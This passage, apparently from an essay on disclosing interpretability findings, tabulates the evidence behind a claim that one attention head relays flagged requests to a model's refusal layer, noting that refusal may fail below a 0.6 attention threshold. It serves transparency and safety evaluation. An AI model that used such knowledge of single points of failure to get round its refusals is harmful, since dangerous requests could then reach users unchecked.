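| Domain | English conversations of up to 2,000 tokens with one flagged request. Nobody has tested code, other languages or longer conversations. |
| Tolerance | At least 0.6 of the attention goes to the flagged position, with no exceptions. The refusal may fail if the attention is lower. |
| How researchers tested it | They measured attention in 10,000 sampled conversations, which they also used to test the whole model. The lowest value was 0.64. They did not search for counterexamples or prove a limit from the weights. |
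| What fails if it is false | The model may answer a dangerous request, because no other known part carries the signal. |

Developers could keep some details private and still disclose most of this. A company might withhold the test conversations, for instance, because they would help people misuse the model. But it could still state how many there were, where they came from and how close the head came to failing.

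The last row is the easiest to leave out because researchers must trace the consequences of being wrong to fill it in. If the second route from the earlier example existed, the entry would be that the model still refuses, and readers could largely ignore the uncertainty about the relay head. With only one route, only the 10,000 tests support the claim that a flagged request will reach the refusal layer.
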